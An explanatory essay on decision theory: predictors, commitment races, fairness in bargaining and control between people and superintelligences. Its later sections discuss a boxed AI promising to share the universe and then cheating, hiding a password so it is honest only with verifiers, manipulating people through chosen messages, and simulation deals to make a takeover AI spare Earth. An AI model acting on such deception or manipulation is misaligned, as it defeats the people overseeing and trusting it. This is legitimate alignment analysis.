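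The discussion of ASP has largely died down. LessWrong's page on the topic, *Agent Simulates Predictor*, is still a stub, and the newest posts it lists are about eight years old. But programs do sometimes have to assess other programs that they can't fully analyse. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma and could read each other's code. Many entrants wrote programs that cooperated only if the opponent's code contained a particular piece of text, which by itself meant "I will cooperate with you". Filan says this doesn't quite make sense when examined closely, but that simple text checks can be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation on its opponent's code. An opponent could exploit such a check by including the text and adding instructions to defect. To get a weaker player's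 cooperation, a stronger player therefore has to make its code simple enough for the weaker one to check that it contains no such instructions.

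## How a weaker player can gain from a stronger one's foresight

In ASP, an agent loses money to a predictor that understands how it makes decisions, but an agent can also lose money to someone who knows almost nothing about it. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein credit to Slepnev, a human plays against a UDT agent that can simulate her completely. Each player writes down an integer from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither receives anything.

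The human doesn't quite know how UDT works, but she has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. She concludes that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1. So she writes 9, and the agent writes 1.

### What the human knows about the agent

| Human writes | Agent's best reply | Human gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 7 | 3 | $7 | $3 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
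| 10 | makes no difference | $10 or nothing | nothing |

If she wrote 10, the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0. Nine is the most she can demand while still giving the agent a reason to go along.

The human can fill in this table without simulating the agent, because she only needs to know that it will foresee her number and that it prefers more money to less. The table gives her a conditional prediction for each of her options, and she writes 9 because of these predictions, so she meets both of Nesov's conditions for control.

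The agent has worked out that the human writes 9. Since this is the only possible human it has to consider, it sees that writing 1 pays $1 and writing anything higher pays nothing. Soares and Fallenstein say the human almost seems to have an "epistemic high ground", and they find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent.

UDT agents don't give in to everyone. In a blackmail problem from the same paper, a researcher who has an agent's source code can release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher dislikes risk and releases the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. A proof-searching UDT agent can prove that refusing leads to no blackmail, because the researcher's decision depends on the agent's own. So it refuses, and the researcher doesn't release the virus.

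The human in the number game gains partly because she has investigated so little. She hasn't read any code. She has heard that UDT is a powerful predictor, so she would write 9 even if this particular agent were disposed to answer 9 with 5. The agent therefore can't prove that answering 9 with 5 would have led her to write 5. If she first checked how the agent responds to 9, her number would depend on that response, and the agent might be able to control her.

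### When the forecast can be wrong

Suppose the agent forecasts her number correctly with probability p. Suppose also that writing 5 always gets her $5, while writing 9 gets her $9 if the forecast is correct and nothing if it is wrong. Writing 9 then gets her 9p dollars on average, which is more than $5 if p exceeds 5/9, or about 56%.

Smaller demands above $5 are worth making only if the predictor is more accurate. Writing 8 beats writing 5 if p is above 62.5%, writing 7 does if p is above about 71%, and writing 6 does if p is above about 83%. A failed demand leaves her with nothing whatever its size, so if she asks for more than $5, she should ask for $9.

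When the agent's forecasts are 60% accurate, she averages $5.40 and the agent 60 cents, and neither gets anything in four games out of ten. Once she has decided to write 9, greater accuracy helps them both. But the agent would do even better if its accuracy were only 50% and she knew it. She would then write 5, and the agent would average at least $2.50, because it would get $5 whenever its forecast was right.

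### Chicken against an omniscient player

The political scientist Steven Brams found the same effect in a theological setting. In *Superior Beings* (2007, first published in 1983), he uses game theory to ask how a being with powers such as omniscience would act differently from us. One of the games is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the superior being's rank first.

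| | Human swerves | Human drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Being swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Being drives on | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the human swerves, the being foresees this and drives on, so she gets 2. If she drives on, he foresees this and swerves to avoid the crash, so she gets 4. She therefore drives on. Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience. It requires that the being is omniscient and that the human knows he is.

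There are 78 structurally different games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Brams notes in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* that in six of these, including Chicken, the human can get her best outcome in this way while the being gets an inferior one. In two more, the human can secure only her second-best outcome, which the being ranks even lower. Both players would prefer another outcome in those two games, but they can't reach it if the being is omniscient and the human knows he is.

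Foresight does help in other games. *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) contrasts Brams's paradox with a paradox of altruism, in which players who try to maximise one another's outcomes all end up worse off. This couldn't happen to an omniscient player.

Brams removes the being's disadvantage in Chicken by changing the rules. In his theory of moves, the players' choices lead only to an initial outcome, and they can then take turns to change course. Suppose both have swerved and the being switches to driving on, which would give him 4. The human can respond by driving on too. Both now face their worst outcome, so the being swerves again. The human then gets 4 and doesn't change course, which leaves the being with 2. He therefore does better to keep swerving when both have swerved.

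Under these rules, the human's original advantage isn't secure either, because her choice is no longer final. If she is driving on and the being has swerved, he can switch to driving on as well, and she then does best to swerve. The rules suit a dispute between governments, which can escalate and back down, better than they suit two speeding cars or two numbers that nobody can cross out. They also don't protect the being in every game, since Brams identifies six that are vulnerable to a second paradox of omniscience.

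### Commitment without an announcement

Bargaining theory has a more familiar version of the human's advantage. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with first explaining, in 1956, how someone can benefit from reducing their own freedom of choice. If you can't accept less than $9 out of $10, and the other side knows it, they must either give you $9 or go without a deal. In the paper's experiment, people could make credible commitments before an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. Responders exploited the chance to commit, but less than theory predicts.

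Such a bargainer has to make the commitment hard to reverse and let the other side know about it. The human in the number game sends no message and can change her mind until the last moment. She only has to be someone who will in fact write 9, because the agent learns her choice by simulating her. If she were going to lose her nerve and write 5, the agent would foresee that too.

A commitment works only if the other side learns of it, so the other side can try to avoid learning of it. One participant in a later forum discussion gave the example of a driver in Chicken who wears a blindfold. Throwing your steering wheel out of the window achieves nothing if your opponent can't see you do it, and if both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. The agent in the number game can do the equivalent by writing its number without simulating the human. This protects the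 agent only if the human knows about it. If she still believes that the agent foresees everything, she writes 9, the agent writes 5, and neither gets anything.

### A sheet of paper marked "Defect"

A sheet of paper with "9" printed on it would do as well against the agent as the human does. In his 2011 comment on control, Nesov approached the problem from the stronger agent's side, asking how one lets a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it control one's decision. Soares and Fallenstein similarly ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

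The sheet makes no choices, so it doesn't control anything. But an agent that always makes the best reply to whatever it faces will still give the sheet $9 and keep $1. The agent loses the same amount whether or not its opponent exercises control.

Nesov suggested that the agent should look past the paper to possible explanations for the number on it, such as the person who wrote it. As with the full box in transparent Newcomb, how the agent would respond to a 9 can affect whether it ever sees one. Suppose someone left the sheet on the table because she expected the agent to give way. If the agent were the kind that refused, she would have written 5 or not bothered. But if a machine had numbered a stack of sheets and this happened to be the ninth, the agent's response would not affect the number.

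The agent may not know where a sheet comes from. Suppose a fraction q of the sheets marked 9 come from authors who would have written 5 if they had expected a refusal, and the rest would be marked 9 regardless. An agent that always accepts gets $1 from every sheet. An agent that always refuses gets $5 from each author who responds to its policy and nothing from the rest, an average of 5q dollars per sheet. So refusing is better if q is above one fifth.

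Nesov called these explanations "potentially more powerful" than the weaker player they account for. For example, the weaker player might be a sheet left by an author who understood the agent very well. The human who writes 9 does so because of what people say about UDT, which might be different if UDT agents regularly refused. Her number could therefore depend on how such agents behave in general, even though she never examined this one.

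It isn't obvious how far back the agent should look, since the author's behaviour has an explanation too. A natural answer is to look for whatever would have been different if the agent had responded differently. That could be the author, someone who taught her to bargain, or nothing at all. Nesov didn't claim to have worked this out, and said he didn't understand how the problem looks to the agent with the epistemic advantage.

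A comment on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about bargaining between artificial superintelligences, applies the same idea to players who turn themselves into rocks with ultimatums. The commenter says that rejecting a rock's ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, which was made by a player who, unlike the rock, could respond to incentives. Hiding a rock's origin doesn't work for long, because if most rocks turn out to be former greedy bargainers, other players will suspect and refuse every rock. In terms of the sheets, this happens when so many authors pose as numbering machines that q rises above one fifth.

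The same test gives a reason to give way to some obstacles. One comment in an exchange on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* considers boulders on a road. An agent that follows UDT or FDT swerves if swerving doesn't lead to more boulders, though it is unclear whether this counts as giving in. To the extent that swerving would bring more boulders its way, the agent doesn't swerve.

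### Refusing some of the time

Refusing every demand above $5 would deter an author who expects it, but the agent can also deter her by refusing only some of the time. For the ultimatum game, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests accepting a demand for $6 out of $10 with probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then averages slightly less than $5 and would have done better to ask for $5. In the number game, the agent can answer 9 by writing 1 with probability just below 5/9, and otherwise writing a number that takes the total above 10.

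| Human demands | Agent accepts with probability just below | Agent's average | Agent's pay if it always accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83.3% | about $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 71.4% | about $2.14 | $3 |
| $8 | 62.5% | about $1.25 | $2 |
| $9 | 55.6% | about $0.56 | $1 |

The figure of 5/9 is also the accuracy a predictor needs before the human gains by writing 9 against it. She does equally badly whether the agent fails to foresee her demand or foresees it and refuses. A perfect predictor can therefore make its foresight useless to her by refusing a little under half the time.

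The table also shows what the rule costs against an opponent that can't respond. A sheet that has 9 on it for reasons unconnected with the agent will still have 9 on it next time, and the agent loses 44 cents on average each time it meets one. If the agent can't tell these sheets from ones written by responsive authors, it still loses less on them than it would by always refusing. Accepting 55% of the time beats always giving way once about one sheet in ten comes from a responsive author, while always refusing needs one in five.

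The loss can be much larger than 44 cents. In a 1984 case from Derek Parfit, two people share a desert island, and one has a bomb and a known disposition to carry out any threat he makes. He uses threats to enslave the other, who regains freedom by visibly becoming someone who ignores all threats. The man with the bomb then briefly forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The other ignores him, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats but irrational to act on it at that moment. If such lapses were rare enough, an updateless agent would consider it rational to ignore the threat even though doing so would kill it, as it would in the case of the box with the bomb in it.

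Refusing 45% of the time also leaves little margin. If the agent accepts 55% of demands for $9, each demand is worth $4.95 on average to the human. But if even 2% of the agents she might meet always give way, a demand for $9 is worth about $5.03, and she should make it. If a quarter of agents always give way, the others must cut their acceptance rate to about 40% to deter her, and each of them then averages only 40 cents from a demand for $9. Yudkowsky himself says that the penalty for unfair demands has to be steep enough that a few exploitable agents in the population don't make such demands worthwhile.

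### Honest disagreement about what is fair

The rule assumes that $5 each is the fair division. This is hard to dispute in the number game, where the players have identical roles, but other games aren't so simple. Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* describes a prisoner's dilemma played four times. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Over the four rounds, each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

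Suppose you can read your opponent's code and find that she will defect once and cooperate three times if you always cooperate. You would get 9 and she would get 14. Although 9 is better for you than 8, you should refuse, because otherwise anyone who can read your code will make you the same offer.

But she may sincerely believe that the fair outcome gives you 11 and her 13. If you accept 11, you reward people for adopting views of fairness that favour themselves. Yudkowsky proposes that you could instead accept an outcome that gives you 10 and her 11. She then gets less than the 12 you think she deserves, so her view of fairness has gained her nothing. You also get less than the 11 she thinks you deserve. Both of you still do better than the 8 you would each get from constant defection. His rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair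 one. Accepting a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6 follows the same rule.

Stuart Armstrong suggested in the comments that each player should get what the other considers that player's fair share. That would give you 11 and her 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But your opponent would get 12 whatever she claims is fair, so she could announce that you deserve only 9, reducing your payoff by 2 without reducing her own. Destroying a little value serves a purpose, because even a small penalty for greedier claims means she can't make them without lowering her own payoff.

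The rule requires each player to have some idea of a fair outcome, and Yudkowsky doesn't say how to find one. He calls the missing method "magical", since utilities have no common scale for comparing the players' shares. *Cooperative Oracles*, which formalises and generalises his proposal, also starts by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

### The race to commit first

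If both players in the number game reason as the human did, each decides to write 9 before finding out what the other will do, expecting the other to foresee this and write 1. The total is then 18, and neither gets anything.

This is the simplest case of a commitment race. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care about history, including whether someone's past malice limited their current options. He calls them consequentialists, in a narrower sense than usual. They give in to credible threats when resisting would be worse for them, and they make threats when they expect the other side to give in. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does.

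According to *The Commitment Races problem*, "before" refers to the order of an agent's thinking rather than to clock time. As each agent thinks, it learns about the other and adapts to the commitments it has learned about so far. In the number game, the agent might write its 1 an hour before the human writes her 9 and still move second, because it has already taken her 9 into account. More computing power makes it easier for an agent to move second by accident.

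A small calculation shows how the race can hurt everyone who takes part. Suppose that some players commit to 9 without finding out about their opponents. The others wait, give way when they meet a 9, and split the money equally when they meet one another. Let r be the fraction who have committed. Then:

- Committing is worth 9 × (1 − r).
- Waiting is worth 1 × r + 5 × (1 − r).

Committing is better whenever r is below 80%, so if players keep committing for as long as it pays, r rises to 80%. At that point, 64% of encounters are between two committed players and produce nothing. Everyone averages $1.80, although each would have had $5 if they had all waited.

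Thinking longer would help players choose sensible commitments, but it would also give them time to learn what others have already committed to. So they have a reason to commit while they still understand little. Kokotajlo worries mainly about AI systems, which could bind themselves by altering their own code. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks the reader to imagine that she could have bound herself to carry out the threat.

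Players who only want to protect themselves can end up in the same position. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but one defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two players' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

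The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can conflict. Suppose two players divide $10, and the rules limit the second player to $5. Under the Nash solution, each gets $5. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the first player gets about $6.67 and the second about $3.33, because the most the first could get is twice the most the second could get. If the first player commits to the Kalai–Smorodinsky share and the second to the Nash share, their demands add up to $11.67, and each believes it is resisting a bully.

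### Answers to the race

In a reply to Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky said that such a race happens only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet an opponent that appears to have committed itself. If players refuse a $9 demand often enough, committing to it earlier gains nothing. In the calculation above, if the players who wait accept the demand only 55% of the time, committing is worth less than waiting, whatever the value of r.

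Kokotajlo agreed and said this was why he had limited his claim to consequentialists in his narrow sense. He was less confident that the AI systems people build will reason as Yudkowsky does, because the standard accounts of rationality that experts would offer are consequentialist in that sense. Wei Dai doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's treatment of one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know either and had been describing properties a solution should have.

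Another objection is that refusing deters only opponents that respond to incentives. An opponent could adopt its own rule against accepting less than $9, for the same reason that the agent adopted a rule against accepting an unfair share. It could even punish the agent for believing that $5 is fair, hoping to make $9 the standard. When Yudkowsky said that an opponent that insists on $9 only hurts itself, a critic answered that the agent also loses its $1.

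*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* attacks the supposed time pressure. A player loses the advantage of going first only when it learns what the other has committed to. A powerful AI can simply decline to simulate the other side until it has made its own commitment, much like the driver who puts on a blindfold. The other side can't rush it, and it can think for as long as it needs to about what to demand. (It can't think indefinitely, because its reasoning might become too large for anyone else to simulate and verify.)

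Players who commit without looking still have to guess what the other will demand. The post's remedy is to let them punish small overlaps lightly. In its example, two players divide a pie, and each commits to taking 51%. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. They begin with 50% each, and the penalties reduce both shares until they settle at 47%. Each player is then 4 points short of 51%, so each destroys 2 points of the other's share beyond the cut to 49%. A slight miscalculation therefore wastes 6% of the pie, whereas in the number game a total of 11 wastes everything.

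The extra half-point penalty is meant to discourage players from demanding 70% on the small chance of meeting someone who asks for only 30%. Without it, a player who did this would still keep 49% against everyone else.

A few days after publishing, the post's author found what could be a fatal flaw. A player might add an exception to its commitment and give way to any opponent that became a rock before realising that the player would give way to it. By definition, these opponents didn't act on the player's policy, so giving way to them doesn't create more of them, and the player gets something from each encounter instead of nothing. But if enough players make the exception, the winning move is to become a rock without thinking about how others will respond, and commitment races may return.

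Whether the exception is safe depends on how an agent's policy can influence someone who hasn't thought about it. The commenter's claim that refusal punishes the decision to become a rock depends on such influence. The post's author at first thought this influence impossible when the other player is too simple to simulate the agent, but later accepted that a complex mind may still use simple methods for some decisions, and that a much simpler player could understand those methods and respond to them. An opponent who knows nothing about a particular agent might still realise that agents in general don't accept $1 out of $10.

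## Control between a person and a superintelligence

The human who writes 9 in the number game gains from the agent's foresight, but the rules allow the agent only to write a number. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at every kind of reasoning, would have other moves, such as talking to her first and choosing its words for their effect on the number she writes. Nesov discusses this kind of case in a short post, *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* (2024). He argues that even in a world where AI can do anything that people do for a purpose, making your own decisions is something no AI can do for you.

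### A proof of what you will do

Nesov accepts that a superintelligence might be better than you at working out what you will decide. He compares the superintelligence to an optimising compiler, a program that translates source code into faster machine code. The meaning of the source code still determines what the machine code does, even if someone has erased the source. Similarly, your brain and a superintelligence's model of you may both carry out your deliberation, the model perhaps more accurately, but your deliberation produces the answer in both.

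Suppose a superintelligence gives you a formal proof that you will leave the house today. You check every line, then stay at home. The proof's conclusion is now false, and a sound system can't prove a falsehood, so the proof can't have been valid. Nesov says that your decision makes the whole situation counterfactual, meaning that you never actually read a valid proof and then act against it. This applies the chicken rule to a prediction supplied by someone else.

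The superintelligence may still know that you will leave, and may keep a proof of it in a drawer. Showing you the proof gives you a new input, and whether a forecast remains correct after you have read it depends on what sort of reader you are:

- If you would leave whatever you read, only the forecast "you leave" can be correct, and it is correct because of your decision.
- If you always do the opposite, neither forecast can be correct.
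- If you always do what a proof says you will do, either forecast would be correct, and the superintelligence settles what you do by choosing which one to show you.

The last two readers behave like the rebel and the conformist in transparent Newcomb. Nesov calls the conformist's habit "no way to live".

The superintelligence can also control the rebel if she defies forecasts that come without a proof. Nobody can show her a valid proof of what she will do, but the superintelligence can keep her at home by telling her that she will leave. Her action then depends on its message as much as the conformist's does. The reader who would leave in any case is the only one of the three whom a forecast can't steer. She also fits Nesov's description, since he speaks of deciding to ignore the proof, which doesn't require contradicting it.

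### Working backwards from the outcome

A superintelligence can influence a person in many ways besides showing her a proof. One commenter under Nesov's post describes a person as a function f(a, b, c, …) that turns inputs into actions. Suppose a is the proof, b is the weather, and c is a phone call from a friend. With some weather and some phone calls, she reads the proof and leaves the house, but with others she might stay home. If the superintelligence arranges all three inputs, the proof may look irresistible even though she left mainly because of the phone call. The commenter also doubts that people can ignore something just because they have resolved to, and expects that some intervention well short of direct brain modification would work on essentially everyone.

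Another commenter points out that a superintelligence could run your decision process backwards, starting from the action it wants and working out what you would have to hear. It would have no reason to show you a proof. If something forced it to, it could search for a proof P whose conclusion is that you will do as P predicts when someone shows you P. No such proof exists for a rebel who defies every prediction they are shown. But a proof can be a very long text, and two proofs of the same conclusion can affect a reader differently, for instance if one of them contains a strong reason to leave the house. Few people would keep to a rule of defiance whatever text they were shown.

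In a third objection, a commenter compares people to water in a kettle. You can boil water by putting the kettle on a lit stove, without knowing or directing what each part of the water does. The commenter argues that you similarly determine an outcome if you can predict how it depends on certain inputs, work out which inputs produce the result you want, and supply them. The commenter thinks anything beyond this is a difference in how people describe the mechanism.

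An AI can steer someone without predicting them accurately. Suppose each message has only a 60% chance of getting you to do what the AI wants, and it can send five. If the attempts are independent, all five fail with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the AI has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. In the discussion of *superintelligence is not omniscience*, one participant says that intelligence is about pushing the world in intended directions, and that even an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, can do this through the answers it chooses. Another replies that such an AI is really an agent that acts by answering questions.

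Nesov's own 2011 sentence implies that a superintelligence that steers you in this way controls what you do. Your action depends on what it tells you, and it chooses what to tell you because of that dependence. You can still be the one who decides, just as the predictor still makes the forecast that a one-boxer controls. The superintelligence can control your action through your deliberation without deliberating for you. One commenter accepts all of this but finds it of little use. The commenter argues that if the superintelligence's control over your circumstances never fails, your decisions serve someone else's goals, because only the immediate cause of your action is in you and the ultimate cause is not.

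### Whether the manipulated person is still there

Nesov answers that overpowering manipulation doesn't decide for you, because the manipulated agent is no longer you. He thinks of an agent as an abstract computation that specifies how the agent would respond to every input it might receive. A physical body is one way of running that computation, and may do so well or badly. Feeding a program strange input, or destroying the computer it was going to run on, doesn't normally change what the program means. A superintelligence that looks only at your response to one contrived input doesn't observe your behaviour as a whole, and if the pressure distorts you enough, it no longer observes you at all.

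This requires a way to distinguish inputs that a person can respond to as herself from inputs that warp her. Nesov calls such a boundary a "membrane". He doesn't define it precisely, and concedes that his post lacks a prerequisite.

Nesov's argument seems to hold by definition, since any action that a superintelligence forces on you doesn't count as yours. A commenter asked what has gone when "you" are no longer present, and whether it would come back if the superintelligence vanished. They also asked why the argument wouldn't apply to someone who repeats whatever a cult leader says. The follower chose to obey and could choose to stop, which is hard to explain if nobody is there to make the choice.

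One way to test the answer is to define "you" in advance, as the whole set of responses you would give to possible inputs, and then look at cases. If a superintelligence rewires your brain so that most of those responses change, it seems natural to say that it has replaced you. The cult follower is harder to classify because most of her responses are now the leader's, but changing one of them, her willingness to obey, would restore the rest.

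The same commenter describes a case that counts against Nesov. A superintelligence wants to help you find a spouse, so it hacks a self-driving taxi and has it bump your car when you and its passenger are both in the mood to meet someone. The superintelligence hasn't changed how you respond to anything, and you like the passenger for your own reasons, but it has determined whom you marry. If Nesov's membrane keeps out every input that someone has chosen for its effect on you, it also keeps out the influence of a friend who seats two single people together at dinner. If it lets such inputs through, a superintelligence can determine much of your life without replacing you.

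So Nesov's answer is partly a redefinition, and it covers only the kinds of manipulation that damage a person's responses. He admits that this way of talking is "not very useful" for keeping anyone present, but he values it as a way to say what we should want.

A superintelligence that wants to know what you would decide can't find out by dictating the answer, just as a pollster can't learn people's opinions by filling in the forms for them. Nesov asks how it would know what you decide if you wait for it to tell you. He applies this to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal under which an AI would pursue what people would want if they knew and understood more. He suspects that the plan may miss the point if the AI imposes the result from outside. But this gives a superintelligence a reason to leave you alone only if it cares what you would decide. For example, if it only wants you to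 leave the house, it loses nothing by manipulating you.

### What a person would need

In the other direction, Nesov doubted in 2011 that a person could predict a superintelligence's responses well enough to control it "unless they let you". For her to control it, several things would have to be true:

1. The superintelligence models her closely enough for its forecast to depend on her choice, and not just on her age or education.
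2. What it does depends on that forecast.
3. She has good grounds for believing both of these things. Otherwise she is like the thief who types numbers into a safe without knowing the code.
4. It has no better policy than responding to her choice.

The human in the number game met these conditions easily because of the agent's reputation and the rules. Outside such a game, a superintelligence is most likely to satisfy the first condition. The fourth is doubtful because an AI that can persuade or overpower people may prefer to do that instead of responding to them. The third is also doubtful because an AI that isn't responsive could pretend to be.

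People can also control a superintelligence that wants them to. If it asks them what to do and acts on their answer, they literally control it, and it has Nesov's reason not to tamper with that answer. A superintelligence that doesn't care what people want is a harder case.

### Bargaining with an AI in a box

In a 2022 essay, Soares argued that decision theory won't make a superintelligence treat us well. Agents that follow functional decision theory (FDT) one-box and cooperate with their copies, and Soares thinks this has misled people into expecting them to be kind. An FDT agent takes both of Newcomb's boxes if they were filled without regard to what it will do, and it defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it because the rock's move doesn't depend on its own.

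Suppose that some people have an AI locked in a box. It wants only to make paperclips, the usual example of a goal indifferent to human life, and it will become a superintelligence if they release it. They offer to let it out in return for half of the universe reachable from Earth. After reading its code, they judge that there is a 50% chance it will keep its word. That gives them a quarter of the reachable universe on average, which is better than they expect from the next AI, so they let it out. Soares argues that they would have released it by the same reasoning even if it was going to cheat them, and it gets twice as many paperclips by cheating.

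This is a version of Parfit's hitchhiker in which the AI is the hitchhiker and people are the driver, but they can't reliably tell whether the AI will keep its word. Let s be the share of the universe that people ask for, and let d be the probability that they would recognise a dishonest AI and keep it locked up. Suppose they always release an honest one. An honest AI gets 1 − s of the universe, and a dishonest one gets 1 − d on average, so the AI does better by being honest only if d is greater than s. To get half the universe, people would have to catch more than half of dishonest AIs, but to get a millionth of it, they would have to catch only slightly more than one in a million.

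Smaller requests therefore look much more promising. A critic of the essay complained that it mostly argues against the hope of getting half the universe, when the serious question is whether an AI would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on people.

Soares replies that even a tiny d may be out of reach. People can probably tell good AIs from bad ones better than chance, but this AI needs to know whether their decision to release *it* depended on what it would later do. Once it is a superintelligence, it can study what they examined, and if they looked in the wrong place, it can become extremely confident that their decision didn't depend on its later behavior. A star system is roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, so to keep even one, the AI would have to put the chance that they could have caught it below 10⁻²⁴ (about the chance of 80 heads in a row), which Soares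 thinks it could do.

The AI could arrange to be honest only with those who can check. In one example, it hides a password in a part of its mind that people can't make sense of. An alien superintelligence reads the password and mentions it, and the AI cooperates. The people see a mind they mostly understand and let the AI out, but it doesn't cooperate with them.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same case with a used car in *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The car costs $8,000 and is worth $10,000 to you if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so buying it makes sense if the chance that it works is above 80%. But if the salesmen can tell that you know nothing about cars, they will bring out the broken ones, so you can't rely on how often cars work in general. A mechanic could get an honest deal in the same showroom.

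Programs can inspect one another's code to predict what they will do. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. People can't inspect an AI this way, and they would need to inspect the superintelligence it will become. The AI could offer them tools for analysing its mind, but they would have no way to check the tools. It might also promise sincerely and be wrong about what it will do later. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

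Soares adds that anyone who could verify such a bargain wouldn't need it, because they would understand minds well enough that they could probably build an AI that gives people good things without one. He also thinks that an AI in a box would manipulate its way out long before any of this mattered. People don't meet the third condition above, and a real superintelligence wouldn't meet the fourth.

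The argument is strong when only the people at the lock can reward the AI. But Soares himself says that an FDT agent would cooperate with the rock if nine in ten of the opponents it expects to meet cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with rocks. He doubts that aliens with such a policy could offer enough to make up for half the universe, but they would only have to offer slightly more than a planet to save one.

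### Payment from worlds that went well

David Matolcsi builds on this possibility in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He traces the idea back to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Suppose that some civilisation like ours builds a superintelligence that shares its aims, and goes on to control a large part of the universe. It spends a little of what it has on simulating societies that are about to build AI. The simulations are so good that an AI that has just seized power can't tell whether its world is real. The simulators watch what it does:

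- If it spares the people on Earth, and alters its own code so that it will leave them free for at least a billion years, the simulators give it ten real planets. It has to do this before it becomes able to find out whether it is in a simulation.
- If it harms people, or starts testing whether its world is real, the best it can expect is a server to run on.

Now suppose an AI seizes power in the real world. By sparing the Earth, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. If p is the probability that it is in a simulation of this kind, sparing the Earth is worthwhile when 10p is greater than 1 − p, so when p is above about 9%. Matolcsi thinks p could be high, because the simulators can run as many simulations as they like. He doesn't consider the offer a threat, since most simulated AIs would do better than if nobody had created them. Despite his title,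 he says the scheme involves no trick, because people in lucky worlds give up planets to save people in unlucky ones.

A commenter replied that the AIs can run simulations too. If people win in 1% of worlds and run a million simulations in each, the AIs that win in the other 99% can run a million in each of theirs. A young AI will then find itself in a human-run simulation only about 1% of the time. The commenter also doubted that the number of simulations should matter at all, since a good decision theory would have the AI choose the policy that leads to the most paperclips across all worlds.

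Let q be the proportion of worlds in which people win, and let K be the number of planets they then give to an AI that would have spared the Earth if it had won. By adopting a policy of sparing the Earth, the AI gains K planets in the worlds where people win and loses one planet in each of the others, so the policy is worth adopting when qK is greater than 1 − q. If people win in 1% of worlds, they have to give more than 99 planets. If they win in one world in a million, they have to give about a million, which is still a tiny fraction of what they would own.

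Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that compares policies. He would run the simulations anyway, because the first AI to seize power might reason more crudely and consider only how likely it is to be in a simulation. Soares also objects that the winners wouldn't know what goals the AIs in other worlds have, since some may aim to make paperclips and others giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi answers that the winners can estimate how common each goal is and divide what they give in the same proportions. Every AI then has the same ratio of what it gains to what it gives up.

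One planet may be far too little compensation, however. An AI might get its probes into space sooner if it turned the whole Earth into a factory. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe out of reach. If one star system is 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, that is about 200 trillion star systems. The winners could compensate the AI for this loss if they are common enough. If they exist in only one world in 10 billion, they couldn't make up for one year's delay even with everything they have.

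### How often people win

How much the winners can offer therefore depends on how common they are. In his replies to Matolcsi, Soares relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history keeps dividing into branches. Even if someone thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will cope with AI, people may not win in half of the branches, because the 50% may reflect uncertainty about whether the problem is easy or hard. If it is hard, people lose in nearly all the branches that resemble ours, and those are the ones in which they need help.

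Soares suggested that the same people might survive in fewer than one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about one in 40 billion trillion. Survivors that rare could hardly get one star in exchange for everything they had. Branches that split from ours long ago might do better, but their inhabitants would have less reason to care about us in particular and many more lost civilisations to rescue.

Matolcsi and another participant replied that Soares couldn't believe this and also think his own work worthwhile. If his existence lowers the chance of an AI takeover by one in 10 billion, then a few random events can change that chance by roughly as much, because a little quantum randomness determined whether his parents had him or a different child. One in 10 billion is about four trillion times larger than one in 2⁷⁵. They estimated that even ten random events that spared him a week's illness would change the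 chance by one in 10 trillion.

Soares answered that 75 well-chosen quantum events fifty years ago could very likely have saved us. He meant the tiny figure mainly for people who can already hear the AI's factories approaching. His best guess was still that 75 events now wouldn't be enough, though he said he hadn't thought about it in detail. The possibility of earlier branching considerably weakens the objection for anyone old enough to have lived through it.

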